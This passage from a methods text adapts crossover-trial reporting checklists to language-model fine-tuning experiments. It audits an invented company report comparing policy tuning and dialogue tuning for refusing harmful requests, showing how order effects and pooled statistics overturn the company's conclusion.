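Dwan and colleagues adapted 14 of the 25 items on a standard checklist for reporting clinical trials to suit crossover trials, and they cite reviews showing why this was needed. In one review of 124 crossover trials of drugs for chronic pain, only 28% reported pain levels at baseline and after the washout. In another review, 81% of 54 trials gave the main outcome for each intervention as a whole. In the invented refusal example, that format would give 70.5% for A and 63.0% for B. Readers could not recover the first-period difference of 10 points or the second-period difference of 5 from those averages.

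The next table adapts the checklist to language models. The entries on training history and last training go well beyond the original, because a model's earlier training usually matters more than a patient's earlier treatments.

| In a crossover trial | For a model checkpoint |
|---|---|
| Reason for the design | Whether the question concerns each intervention alone or the whole sequence, and why branching was not enough |
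| Participants | Name and hash of the starting checkpoint; every earlier fine-tune, edit, merge and unlearning pass in order, with gaps in the record marked |
| No direct equivalent | What data the model was trained on last before each evaluation, and how much |
| Interventions | Data, steps, learning rate and optimizer state; for steering, the vector, layer, tokens and strength |
| Sequences and periods | The orders used, the number of copies in each, and the reason for choosing them |
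| Washout | Reloading or counter-training, the tolerance set in advance, and the result of every reset or residue test |
| Baselines by sequence and period | The score immediately before each intervention |
| Sample size and randomisation | Number of independent runs, their seeds, the variation between them, and any checkpoints that several sequences share |
| Dropouts | Failed, repeated and excluded runs, by sequence and period, with reasons |
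| Outcome measures | Test prompts, judge version, system prompt, safeguards and dates of scoring |
| Results | Scores for each intervention in each period, as well as the overall comparison |
| Harms | Side effects on abilities and behaviours that the interventions did not target |
| Limitations | The largest plausible carryover gap and the gap that would overturn the conclusion |

A report needs to give the order of the training datasets as well as their names. In the late-pretraining experiment by Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, the safety text protected refusal only when it came last, but a list of dataset names would be the same for both copies of the model.

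The record of history and resets can be short, as in this invented entry: "We instruction-tuned the model in March, unlearned 400 customer records in May and, last, ran safety preference training on 20,000 pairs in June. We reloaded the original file before every run. The largest average difference in log probability after a reset was 0.002, compared with normal variation of 0.001 to 0.003."

Failed runs should be reported separately because a failure may be a form of carryover. If an unlearning pass leaves a model fragile and the next fine-tune makes it incoherent, excluding that run hides the effect of the order. Dwan and colleagues ask trialists to report participant losses separately by sequence and period, so that readers can see whether the losses cluster after one treatment.

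Teams should also report any carryover test they ran, particularly if its result led them to drop the second period. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether the team planned a first-period analysis or chose it after seeing the data.

### An invented report, audited line by line

Li's *Risk of Bias Tool 2 for Crossover Trials* sets out questions for judging a published crossover trial. Did equal numbers of participants follow each sequence? If not, did the analysis account for changes over time? Did enough time pass for carryover to disappear? For a checkpoint, the last question becomes whether the reset worked.

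Suppose a company compares two ways of making its model refuse harmful requests more often. Policy tuning trains the model on written rules, and dialogue tuning trains it on sample conversations. The company concludes that dialogue tuning is better. The table gives each line of the company's report, with an auditor's notes on it.

| Line in the report | Auditor's notes |
|---|---|
| "We used our production model, which refuses 60% of harmful requests." | The line omits the model's history. Internal records show an unlearning pass in May and safety training in June, so the result may not hold for a model without them. |
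| "Twelve copies received both kinds of tuning, eight of them with policy tuning first." | The split is unequal, and the team gives no reason for it. Any rise in scores over time will favour dialogue tuning, which came second in most copies. |
| "Between tunings, we trained each copy on general chat until refusal was within 2 points of baseline." | A team that can make twelve copies has the original file and could have reloaded it. A matching refusal rate does not show that the first tuning has gone. |
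| "We repeated three second-period runs that gave incoherent answers." | The team does not say which tuning came first in those copies. The failures may themselves be carryover. |
| "A carryover test was not significant (p = 0.15), so we pooled both periods." | This is the two-stage method. With these numbers of copies, the test would miss a gap of nearly 6 points about half the time. |
| "Dialogue tuning did better, at 75.0% against 73.7% (p = 0.02, 12,000 answers each)." | The p-value counts answers as independent subjects. The experiment has twelve copies. |
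| "Both methods raise refusal." | The auditor can check this against the first-period scores. |

Carryover can't be detected from the averages of 75.0% and 73.7% alone, but an appendix breaks the scores down by order and period and gives a standard deviation of 3 points between runs.

| Order | Copies | First-period refusal | Second-period refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, then dialogue | 8 | Policy: 72 | Dialogue: 78 |
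| Dialogue, then policy | 4 | Dialogue: 69 | Policy: 77 |

Both tunings score higher when they come second, dialogue tuning by 9 points and policy tuning by 5, even though every copy had returned to its baseline refusal rate before the second tuning. Something other than the second tuning must have raised these scores, possibly the chat training, a residue of the first tuning, or a change in the judge. The judge could have changed between runs because the team scored each copy as it finished. Rescoring the saved checkpoints together would show whether this contributed, without any new training.

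Whatever the cause, dialogue tuning benefits more from it in the company's average, because eight of its twelve scores come from the second period. Policy tuning trails by 6 points in the larger group and leads by 8 in the smaller one. Weighting the two orders equally puts policy tuning ahead by 1 point, reversing the company's ranking. With copies as subjects, the 95% interval runs from −1.9 to 3.9, so the pooled data don't support either ranking.

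The first period avoids the carryover problem, and policy tuning leads there by 3 points (interval −1.1 to 7.1). This is weak evidence that policy tuning is better, and it does not support the claim that dialogue tuning is.

The results still support the claim that both methods raise refusal. On fresh copies, policy tuning raised it by 12 points (interval 9.6 to 14.4) and dialogue tuning by 9 (5.7 to 12.3), assuming the original 60% was measured with the same prompts and judge. These figures don't depend on the counter-training, the repeated runs or the second period. They apply only to this checkpoint, with its earlier unlearning and safety training. Because the company ran no sham fine-tune, they also don't show how much of the increase came from the content of the training data.

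To find out which method is better, the company should branch new runs from the original file instead of the counter-trained copies. Detecting a true difference of 3 points with 90% power takes about 21 runs per method, by the sample-size formula that Kirouane and Petrocheilos use. The company already has twelve usable first-period runs, so it needs about 30 more.
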